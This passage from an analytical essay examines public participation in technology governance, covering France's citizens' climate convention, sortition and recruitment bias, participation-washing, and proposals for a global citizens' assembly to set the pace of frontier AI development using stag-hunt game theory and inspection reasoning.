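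The effect of participation on safety depends on what happens when the participants can't agree. If a company needs permission to release a model, each extra veto makes a release less likely. If the company can release the model unless someone passes a rule against it, extra vetoes over new rules make the release harder to stop. AI developers in most countries are closer to the second situation.

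German coal policy shows how slowly a broad group can act. In 2018 the government asked a commission of stakeholders, including industry, unions, environmental groups and people from mining regions, to plan the end of coal power. They agreed on 2038 at the latest, which allowed many more years of the pollution that had killed people since the reactors closed. But Germany had no end date before the commission met, and a faster plan might have failed in parliament. Getting the mining regions to agree meant ending coal later, and that delay may have been unavoidable.

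A veto can also make people more willing to accept a safeguard. Countries need somewhere to bury nuclear waste, and few towns want it. Nevada vetoed a US national repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overruled it. Nevada's politicians kept fighting, and by 2011 the federal government had stopped funding the project. Used fuel remains at dozens of sites around the country. Finnish law gave local councils a veto that the government could not overrule, and the council of Eurajoki voted in 2000 to accept a repository. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors and stood to gain jobs and taxes, so its decision was easier than Nevada's. Still, the comparison suggests that overruling local people doesn't always get a safeguard built sooner.

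A government could give a public panel a one-sided veto over AI, allowing it to delay a release but not an emergency safety measure. The panel could still delay a model that would have made people safer, such as one that finds software faults before criminals do.

### Is participation the wrong remedy?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a broader case against participation. He supports democracy but has five objections to involving more people more deeply in more decisions about AI.

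- **Weak grounds:** many decisions about AI are not the kind that need public approval to be legitimate.
- **Redundancy:** legislatures, courts and regulators already govern much of what AI does.
- **Cost:** participation uses a lot of time and money, and the burden can fall unfairly on people who have little of either.
- **Moral blind spots:** participants can overlook moral problems, so a popular decision may still be unjust.
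- **The wrong response:** if an algorithm treats people unjustly, asking more people to take part may not correct the injustice.

Himmelreich would prefer to make the existing administration more democratic. For an algorithm that wrongly denies people benefits, this might mean giving a regulator the power to inspect it and giving claimants a quick way to appeal. Claimants could then get their money without having to spend time in workshops.

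Defenders of expert leadership also argue that scientific truth comes from testing, not agreement, and that exaggerated fears and hopes both distort public discussion of AI. Ter-Minassian (2025), who summarises this view in *Democratizing AI Governance*, gives the example of the covid-19 pandemic, when she says epidemiologists' expertise had to override public opinion on lockdowns. The example only partly supports the argument, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but their training didn't equip them to decide how much lost schooling was acceptable in return.

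Ter-Minassian herself favours combining experts with public deliberation, and her arguments answer some of Himmelreich's objections. On redundancy, she points out that civil society groups had little part in negotiating the EU's AI Act, so existing institutions don't represent everyone affected. On knowledge, she argues that many important decisions about AI concern its effects on society, which people can understand without knowing how to build a model.

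On cost, she describes France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which paid its 150 members and compensated them for any lost earnings. Paying members removes much of the unfairness to people who can't afford to attend, but it makes participation more expensive. The convention cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 per member. A government could hire many safety inspectors for that sum, and Himmelreich's objection is strongest when participation and inspection compete for the same budget.

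De Troya and colleagues take up part of Himmelreich's proposal in their study of the Dutch welfare program, citing him in support of working with organisations that already protect citizens, such as ombudsman offices. A Dutch municipal ombudsman reports to the city council, and the city has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. A panel of volunteers could not demand that cooperation. The ombudsman employee who noticed that out-of-date records could lead to wrongful refusals was doing something close to her normal job. This supports Himmelreich's preference for stronger institutions, but it also shows why those institutions need to hear from outsiders.

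Himmelreich's objections apply less well to frontier AI than to a welfare program. The claim that participation is redundant depends on another institution doing what participation would do. Laws, courts and elected councillors already constrain a benefits office. Far fewer rules cover how a company decides that a powerful new model is safe enough to release, and the people at risk include many who never use the model and live under other governments.

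### Which dangers would remain after good deliberation?

Better methods could prevent much of the harm in these cases. Flattery came from treating ratings as a measure of what was good for people. Lichtenstein and colleagues found errors of fact, which experts can correct if participants have time to listen. Mixed groups and good moderation can limit polarisation. Germany's closures were a response to voters, and politicians would still fear losing elections if citizens' panels were abolished.

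Public participation takes time and money. A government can reduce the cost and delay by consulting the public only on important questions, but any real deliberation will still require some of both. Participation that gives the public real influence over safeguards also gives it the power to block them. Limiting that power may be sensible, but it places the exercise lower on Arnstein's ladder, which ranks participation by how much power citizens have.

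The hardest case is when the public understands the risks and still chooses the option that causes more deaths on average, as in the example of the two power stations. If officials follow that choice, participation makes the technology less safe by the usual measure of harm. If they refuse, they put their own values above the public's on a question where experts have no special authority. Safety then conflicts with people's right to a say, and giving the public better information would not resolve the conflict.

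## What stops participation from changing decisions?

Participation often changes nothing because the people who asked for advice don't have to act on it. Some never meant to change anything. Organisers can also leave the most important question off the agenda, recruit an unrepresentative panel or run out of time. After a panel reports, its members go home while lobbyists keep working. France's citizens' assembly on climate ran into most of these problems, even though it had more money and a bolder promise behind it than almost any other assembly.

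### France's climate convention

In November 2018 the "yellow vest" protesters began occupying roundabouts across France, partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron responded in part by setting up the Citizens' Convention for Climate, an assembly of 150 people chosen by lot. The prime minister asked them for measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to Parliament or to ministers who could act directly. In return, he wanted proposals that were ready to become law.

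Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who attended as accredited observers, describe the process in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. The members met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. They split into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption, questioned experts, and had a team of lawyers to put their ideas into legal language.

Members approved 149 measures, voting on them in 44 blocks. They rejected one block, a 28-hour working week, and only 60 per cent supported a lower motorway speed limit. Every other block received at least 85 per cent support. Voting in blocks probably raised these figures, because a member who disliked one measure could oppose it only by rejecting everything grouped with it.

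Macron accepted 146 measures and refused the lower speed limit, a 4 per cent tax on company dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. But he had promised more than a president can deliver. Ministers reworked many of the proposals into a bill, members of the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments, and Macron couldn't get enough support in Parliament for the one referendum he had agreed to hold.

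People still disagree about how much of the convention's work survived. According to Modern Ghana, the government said in early 2021 that it had implemented 75 proposals and was working on 71 more. Foulon and Delage's *An Analysis of the Climate Bill* compared the proposals with the bill as it stood that May. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) looked at the convention's longer-term results.

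| Who counted | Implemented as proposed | Changed, partial or in progress | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, early 2021 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Foulon and Delage, May 2021 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times, but mostly because people disagree about what it means to adopt a proposal. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The bill reduced the limit to two and a half hours, which Foulon and Delage say affected only five routes, all unprofitable for Air France. A minister could say the bill adopted the proposal to ban short flights, while a convention member could say it rejected it. Campaigners also disputed the government's count. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne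 pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government counted as at least partly implemented but had left out of the budget bill where they belonged.

The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 overall, and 2.5 for whether it would achieve the emissions target fairly. About 20 of the 96 people who graded the response gave it zero. They also gave zero to many individual measures, however closely the government had followed them. Without those protest votes, the overall average would have risen from 3.3 to only about 4.2.

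The government estimated that the bill would deliver between half and two-thirds of the target, and France's High Council on Climate thought the true effect would be smaller. Still, Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume, and that some of its ideas were new to the political debate.

The members could also have tried to bypass Parliament by asking for a referendum on their technical measures, but between 60 and 80 per cent voted against it. Some thought the public knew too little, or would use the vote to punish Macron, and others dreaded campaigning. Yet in a national survey, more than 65 per cent of people supported each of the measures proposed for a referendum.

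Giraudet and colleagues recommend that a sponsor commit in advance to a procedure for following up proposals. A government can promise only to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each refusal, as agencies must on Taiwan's Join platform. It can keep that promise without a vote, and journalists can easily check whether it has. The government can still refuse every recommendation, but it has to do so publicly.

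### Who chooses the question

The committee that ran the French convention organised the groups around how people use energy. This left out most questions about how France produces it, including the future of nuclear power, which supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. The members could have reached a strong consensus on climate policy without discussing one of its most divisive parts.

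Participants can narrow an agenda too, when a vocal minority influences what the others consider. In the convention's first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax to limit emissions. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention never seriously discussed the tax again, and by the final session 57 per cent of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase.

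A restricted question about AI can make opposition look like support. Suppose a company asks 100 people which safeguards a new model needs. Sixty would prefer the company not to build the model, but that isn't an option, so all 100 choose the strictest safeguard on the list. The company can then truthfully report unanimous support for that safeguard, and readers will probably assume that the public wants the model. NASA similarly asked participants in its asteroid forums how to carry out a mission, not whether to fly it.

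Claudia Chwalisz leads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. In a speech that demnext summarised in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she said that AI companies set the agenda and often keep key questions off it.

The simplest remedy is to include "don't build it" among the options. A more ambitious one is to take the choice of question away from the sponsor. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot picks the subjects for the region's assemblies. But with a completely open agenda, members can spend their first weekends deciding what to talk about. Berghmans (2024), who observed the French convention, advises organisers to accept some framing so that deliberation can start, but to design the process with the citizens.

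### Who accepts an invitation

A lottery gives people an equal chance of being invited, but most decline, and those who accept may care more about the subject. Suppose half of a country is worried about AI, and an organiser writes to 10,000 people who are split the same way. If 6 per cent of the worried people accept and 2 per cent of the others do, the organiser gets 300 worried volunteers and 100 who aren't worried. Three-quarters of the volunteers are worried, compared with half of the country.

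Balancing the lottery, known as stratified sortition, can fully correct some imbalances. If graduates make up 30 per cent of the population but 60 per cent of the volunteers, the organiser draws 30 graduates and 70 non-graduates for a panel of 100. But if worry about AI is equally common in every age group, region and level of education, balancing the panel for those traits won't change the number of worried members, which will still be about 75.

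The French convention had this problem. Its members cared more about the environment and trusted others more than other French people did, though their political leanings matched the country's fairly well. The organisers had started with 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and selected 190. They set quotas for age, sex, education, region, type of settlement and job, but didn't ask about attitudes to climate change.

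Some of the quotas also proved hard to fill. Managers and professionals made up 14 per cent of members but 9 per cent of the population, while skilled industrial workers made up 8 per cent of members but 13 per cent of the population. Organisers can't match every combination of traits either, because the French categories allow more than 24,000 combinations, many of them rare or impossible, and there were only 150 seats. A panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of rural people without including anyone who is both.

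An organiser can also balance a panel by attitude, as South Korea did with opinions about its reactors. This requires a reliable estimate of public opinion, which usually comes from a survey. Many people refuse to answer surveys too, but fewer refuse a ten-minute survey than an invitation to give up seven weekends.

Raising the response rate is a better remedy, because it also helps with traits that nobody has measured. In the example above, if 30 per cent of worried people and 25 per cent of the others accepted, the worried share of the pool would fall from 75 to 55 per cent. Pay, childcare and compensation for lost wages all help to raise the rate. Random invitations by phone or post also make it harder for fake participants created with AI to get in, which is a reason to accept low response rates rather than open a website to everyone.

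### Money and time

Good recruitment and long deliberation are expensive. These budgets cover different things, so they are only a rough guide.

| Exercise | Budget | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Camden's consultation on care, 2025–26 | £31,500, excluding staff and evaluation | Over 1,000 online, with a panel of up to 41 |
| NASA's asteroid forums, 2014 | Under $200,000 | 186, for one day |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | £500,000 | About 20,000 at meetings |
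| French climate convention, 2019–20 | €6.7 million | 159, for seven long weekends |

The French organisers planned to spend €4.5 million but spent about €6.7 million, or €42,000 for each of the 159 people they counted as participants. At that rate, a global assembly of 100 people would cost €4.2 million, plus long-haul flights and interpreters. Meeting online would save on travel, but the organisers would have to provide reliable internet connections and find hours that suit participants in both Lima and Jakarta.

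The members' daily allowance of €84, or €1,462 for someone who attended throughout, accounted for less than 4 per cent of the French spending. Cutting it would save little and make it harder for poorer people to attend, so organisers who need to save money should look elsewhere first.

Delay can be a bigger obstacle than expense. More than two years passed between Macron's announcement and the final law, though a transport strike and the covid-19 pandemic caused some of the delay. Chwalisz pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If a company releases a new model while a panel is still studying the previous one, the panel's advice may be out of date when it arrives.

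A standing panel, whose members have already learned the basics, could answer a narrow question within weeks. It would also spread the cost of recruitment and training over several decisions. But its members would gradually get to know the experts and officials and become less like the public they represent, so the organiser would need to replace some of them regularly.

### Who can keep up the pressure

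Organised interests have an advantage after a panel reports because they pay people to follow a bill through every committee, while panel members have jobs to return to. In France, some members founded an association to monitor the government's response, and at least six joined political parties and ran for office, but most people can't do that.

It is hard to prove that lobbying weakened a particular proposal. The French convention wanted to ban advertising that people have not chosen to see, such as posters in the street, but the bill mostly abandoned this aim. According to a table published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the reasons were freedom of expression, freedom of enterprise and property rights. Advertisers also stood to gain from the change, but the legal objection may have been enough without lobbying. A sponsor could make such cases easier to judge by publishing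 whom its officials met between the panel's report and the final decision. It could also pay panel members to return and question ministers, as the French government did once.

Panels often make little use of contributions from people outside them. The public sent the French convention about 3,400 contributions through its website, and the members left them largely unused because they already had too much to read. People who repeatedly get no reply will probably stop writing, so organisers shouldn't invite more contributions than they can read and answer.

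Language excludes people less visibly. OpenAI's 2025 survey excluded people who couldn't read English, and Anthropic's public constitution included only Americans. Someone who speaks only Amharic may use a chatbot that makes dangerous mistakes in Amharic, but she couldn't have taken part in either exercise. Translating the questions would help, but organizers would also have to recruit people in Ethiopia, explain the subject to them and pay them for their time.

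Communities can build some AI systems themselves. Masakhane, a network of researchers from across Africa, builds translation software for African languages with the people who speak them. These speakers contribute as researchers and translators and help decide what the project does. This gives them much more influence over their own software than a survey would, but it doesn't give them influence over the largest companies' models.

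### Participation as display

A sponsor may gain from being seen to consult people even if it ignores them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct a chatbot are working to improve a product, often without being paid or even knowing it. Consultation collects people's opinions for a particular project. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which participants share power. A company can obtain labour or opinions and describe the exercise as if it had shared power.

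Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation can't repair a system whose purpose is unjust. If a landlord uses software to find reasons to evict people, having tenants help improve its accuracy would only make the evictions more efficient. They want companies to recognise and pay for participants' work, record when participation fails, and adapt it to each setting, which conflicts with the industry's preference for methods that work the same way everywhere.

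Birhane, Isaac and colleagues are more hopeful in *Power to the People?* (2022), but they too warn that developers can co-opt participation and that it can't solve every problem with AI. They look at what participants gain and who controls the result. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that gathered recordings from Māori speakers to build speech software. It kept control of the data so that outside companies couldn't simply take it, and the speakers' own community decided how to use the software.

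Evidence from inside AI companies supports much of this criticism. *Going public* (Groves, 2023) reports 12 interviews, nine of them with practitioners in commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees mostly believed that participation could help make AI good for society, but they described it as expensive and scattered among separate teams, and some worried about exploiting participants. Companies also had little incentive to be open about what they did. Teams working on general-purpose models can't easily decide whom to invite, because they don't know who will use the models or for what. As a result, participation was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions.

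Twelve interviews can't represent a whole industry, and the companies have done more since. For example, OpenAI's survey led to at least one change in its rules. But the participants still had no power to require that change, so Groves's main finding has held up reasonably well.

Participation can make AI safer even when participants have no power over decisions. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that many developers are starting to treat public feedback as necessary for their systems to work well. The essay focuses on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults. A volunteer who finds a way to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot may prevent harm even if nobody asks for her views on AI policy. The developer would be misleading people only if it presented her work as democratic control.

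An outsider can tell whether a consultation is real or just for show by asking the sponsor, before it begins, which decision is still open, who will make it and what result would change it. A sponsor that can't answer probably doesn't expect to change anything.

### Working through ombudsmen and civil society groups

Some organisations already hear from people whom technology has harmed. Consulting these organisations avoids the expense of recruiting a new panel for every decision, and their staff often know which documents to ask for. De Troya and colleagues tested this approach with the Dutch city's welfare program in three-hour workshops.

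Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, partly to increase trust in government. This city's register listed 18 systems in use. Few welfare claimants could do much with such a list, and Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it wasn't clear whom Rotterdam's register was meant to inform. Auditors and academics have proposed writing registers for watchdogs instead.

Staff from civil society groups found gaps that a claimant would probably have missed. They asked whether the city's risk assessments covered the version of the software now in use, and what anyone did with its incident reports. They also added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts.

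One of them questioned the register's assurance that a caseworker always makes the final decision. Caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify disagreeing with the program in a written report, so it is easier to agree even when the program is wrong. The city could reduce this danger by checking a sample of the cases where caseworkers agreed with the program, as well as those where they didn't.

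The ombudsman's staff contributed less to the map of the system. They said their work was about people, and one thought the register gave only "the illusion of explanatory power". An organisation that is good at helping claimants may not be good at analysing software, so a city would do better to consult several kinds of intermediary.

Intermediaries have their own interests, such as pleasing their funders or winning publicity, and they hear mostly from people who complain. They are better at finding faults than at deciding which risks the public would accept. Most public ombudsmen oversee government bodies, so they couldn't make a private AI developer open its files. Using this approach for frontier AI would require a law giving a watchdog that power.

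### When governments have followed the advice

Giraudet and colleagues note that most of the nearly 200 mini-publics researchers have studied had little effect, because politicians picked out the conclusions they liked. They name Ireland as an important exception. Its citizens' assemblies led to three referendums, and voters agreed with the assembly in two of them, on same-sex marriage and abortion. Irish governments can't change the constitution without a referendum, so the recommendations had a clear route to a binding decision. Politicians also made up a third of the assembly that considered marriage, so Parliament had members who understood the proposal and could defend it.

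In two other cases where governments quickly followed a panel's advice, the work under review had been suspended. Cambridge had paused the riskier genetic research while its review board worked, and South Korea had paused construction of its reactors. Officials couldn't just ignore the reports, because they had to decide whether work would resume. A panel is much easier to ignore when the project continues during the consultation.

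The form of the advice seems to matter too. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded more to detailed proposals. Detail may make a proposal easier to carry out, but experts and officials may also have already favoured the most detailed proposals. The government also preferred incentives to regulation. If other governments do the same with AI, a panel that asks for more money for safety research will have a better chance than one that asks for a ban on releasing untested models.

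Sponsors are most likely to adopt a panel's recommendations when they ask it a specific question they haven't already settled, have the authority to act on the answer, and can't go ahead with the decision until the panel reports. These conclusions come from a handful of cases, and governments may be most willing to create these conditions when they already expect to like the answer.

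## Could a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

A citizens' assembly could help decide what developers must show before they build more capable models. It couldn't detect a laboratory secretly developing them faster or make a government slow down. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI, after a series of warnings from people who build the technology.

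### Calls for a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

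Both conditions had to hold, so public enthusiasm couldn't make up for scientists' doubts. But the signatories didn't define public buy-in, and the result could depend on how it was measured. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of what the public thinks of different proposals. Voters could also approve superintelligence in a referendum while an assembly whose members had studied the subject rejected it, or the other way round.

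In July 2026 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), in which Tang reads out the request. The request was more cautious than the 2025 statement, because governments could develop the tools and then decide not to use them.

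Dario Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators with employee-level access inside AI companies, shared safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible. None of these steps gives the public a role. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge within hours.

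Amodei didn't want democratic countries to slow down by more than America's lead over China, since Chinese developers would then overtake them. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the laboratories that they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". By December Bengio had written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving, according to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026).

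### Landemore's three stages

Landemore has argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI since at least 2023, when she co-wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Patel and Wilson (2025) made a similar case for a global assembly in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*. By August 2026 Landemore doubted there was time to start with a worldwide assembly, so she proposed three stages that would run at different speeds.

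1. **Consultation by chatbot:** within months, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Each service has roughly a billion users a month. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution and show where regions disagree.
2. **Online deliberation:** people would discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct both the text and the reasons that the models had given for it.
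3. **Assemblies:** local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly. It could ratify, amend or replace the draft, and Landemore thinks the UN should convene it.

If AI develops as quickly as some people fear, the world would at least have the draft from the first stage. But that stage gives the most control to the companies the public is supposed to guide. Landemore acknowledges that these companies' models aren't neutral. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She suggests having several models debate so that people can inspect a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control all the models.

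Landemore accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. In the United States that took 132 years, from the ratification of the Constitution in 1788 to the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920. A plan for a fast-moving technology can't rely on such slow corrections.

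The August plan is mainly about what AI is for, while *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) addresses how fast it should advance. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials resist regulation at home by saying that China would win, so ending the international race would also remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

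### Is the race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang say the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a hare.

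For example, two sides each choose whether to pace their development or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives made-up payoffs for the side making the choice.

| | The other side paces | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a side is sure its rival will pace, it should pace too, because 4 is more than 3. If it is sure its rival will race, it should race, because 2 is more than 0. Usually it isn't sure. If the rival paces with probability p, pacing yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Pacing is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds. If the chances are even, racing yields 2.5 and pacing yields 2, so both sides may race even though both would rather slow down together.

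Trust gets harder with more companies. Suppose six are in the race, and one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown. If each company thinks that each of the other five is 90 per cent likely to pace, independently, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent, which is below two-thirds, so every company races.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance about each other more than they need a world authority to coerce them. This follows only if each side values a shared slowdown more than a lead. In the table below, only the payoff for racing alone has changed.

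| Payoff for racing while the other side paces | Pacing is better if the other side's chance of pacing is above |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 57% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 4 | No chance is high enough |
| 5 | No chance is high enough |

If the payoff for racing alone is above 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 5, a side does better by racing whether its rival paces (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so even a perfect guarantee that the rival will pace doesn't make pacing the better choice. The payoffs have to change. For example, a penalty of 2 for racing alone would cut that payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the stag hunt.

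The players' beliefs about how dangerous AI is can determine which game they are playing. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if it goes well and −4 if it ends in disaster. A player who puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent will value racing alone at 3 on average and see a stag hunt, while one who puts the chance at 10 per cent will value it at 5 and see a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead might ruin everyone, including whoever is ahead. Trump evidently doesn't. If either government sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race and the other will have to follow. Better scientific evidence of the danger might change a government's mind, but a citizens' assembly wouldn't produce that evidence.

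### What an assembly would add to inspection

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Evaluators inside the laboratories could do some of this verification. But the laboratories would hire these evaluators and define the danger thresholds themselves, so a rival government would have little reason to believe a favourable report.

This is a real gap, and a simple calculation can show when a trusted witness would make a difference. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that an American laboratory is pacing, and that inspectors would catch 90 per cent of secret training runs. If the inspectors report finding nothing, the chance that the laboratory is pacing rises to 91 per cent, above the two-thirds threshold. If Beijing suspects that the inspectors would hide half of what they caught, the same report raises the chance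 only to 65 per cent, and Beijing should race.

But if the inspectors can catch only 30 per cent of secret runs, a report that everyone trusts raises the chance that the rival is pacing to just 59 per cent. An assembly can't improve the inspectors' equipment or get them into a hidden data centre. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) lists what a slowdown would have to make time for: checks against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. All three are mostly technical work. Good inspection also makes misplaced trust less harmful. If a pacing country finds out early that its rival is racing, it can catch up and might end with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Pacing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival is pacing is above 50 per cent.

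Specialists can also serve as witnesses in place of lay citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with experts from many countries and has no citizens' panel. Its record also shows that a credible witness can do little against a government that has already decided to act. In March 2003 the agency's director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded later that month.

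An assembly would be more useful in deciding what the inspectors should look for. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. The difficulty is partly technical. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so no one could carry out an assembly's vote to halve its speed.

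Members could instead set a condition for release. An assembly might decide that releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. By the earlier calculation for model releases, a developer could then release a model only if evaluators put the chance of danger below 1 per cent. The pace would depend on how quickly developers could produce convincing evidence. Evaluators would still have to estimate the probability of danger, which is very difficult for a new kind of model.

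The condition could also differ between uses. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told a Japanese broadcaster that AI tools range from bicycles to rockets. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), she wants safe uses such as translation to keep accelerating, with computing power shifted to them from the least understood systems. But a single general-purpose model can both translate a leaflet and break into a network, so an assembly would often have to limit what a model can do, whatever its owner sells it for.

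### Months of deliberation

France's climate convention met over nine months, and AI may change a great deal in that time. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, cites a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found that progress at Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast as before. Nine months at that rate would bring about as much progress as 18 months did previously. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a conference panel that opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code by early 2027. The scenario was a prompt for discussion, but many of the people there worked in the laboratories and thought there was very little time left.

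One reply from supporters is that assemblies could deliberate faster. Taiwan's 447-person assembly met for an afternoon, and *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's own website, adds that software combined the proposals the same day. An afternoon may be enough for a question about labels on adverts, but members weighing a global slowdown would need much longer to hear both sides.

Another reply is to train the members in advance. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a representative council of 100 people for the United States, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool that included AI companies' own drafts. But experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, so the companies could influence the people judging their work.

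DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* suggests that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This works only if development, including model training, stops while an assembly meets, as genetic research did in Cambridge.

A citizens' assembly would do best to take up questions whose answers will still apply after the next model comes out, such as how much evidence a company must provide before releasing any model.

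### Secret and dangerous information

To judge how fast AI should advance, members would need to know what the newest models can do. Some of that information, such as an unfixed software flaw or a step in making a pathogen, could help an attacker, and some would be valuable to a competitor. If each of 100 members had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent.

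Members don't need most of these details. Someone can decide whether to accept a 1 per cent risk of a pandemic without learning how to cause one. Experts could give them a summary of how severe a danger is, how likely it is and how certain those estimates are, and leave out the method. The members would then depend heavily on whoever wrote the summary. An organiser could reduce this dependence by letting two groups of experts with opposing views see the full evidence and having each tell the assembly whether the summary is fair.

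### Members from authoritarian states

A global assembly also needs members who can speak freely. In a group of 100 drawn in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China. Organisers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit them, or a way to reach people that it didn't block. Officials could screen the list, coach the members or punish them when they got home. If all 17 had to vote as the government wished, a proposal it opposed would need 51 of the other 83 votes, or 61 per cent, to get a majority.

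China isn't the only such country. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, calculated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies. That figure includes India, which many would still call a democracy, but without India the share would still be a majority or close to one.

A secret ballot would hide members' votes but not what they say in discussion. Publishing the votes by country would expose a bloc that had voted under orders, but would also weaken the secrecy that protects individuals. Recruiting Chinese people who live abroad would be safer for them, though they may think differently from people in China. Leaving China out would defeat the purpose, since Beijing is one of the two governments that most need reassurance. But Washington might reject any verdict that coached members helped reach. So the assembly would struggle to be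 both representative of humanity and credible to all parties.

### Governments that refuse limits

Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let an outside body limit its AI development. The White House accord, signed six days after Landemore and Tang published their essay, is voluntary and gives the public no role, and the UN's Global Dialogue makes no rules.

Landemore compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gives campaigners a standard to cite. She doesn't expect the constitution to bind anyone in court, but she says a country that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable supplies of chips and computing power.

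The threat over chips would have little effect on the countries setting the pace. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to the Korea Times. Countries with very little computing power can't punish the United States by withholding it. They would have more influence over smaller countries that depend on imports, but those countries aren't setting the pace. Landemore says the Universal Declaration gained force "over decades". A norm that took that long might also come too late for AI, which she thinks could move too fast for an ordinary assembly to keep up.

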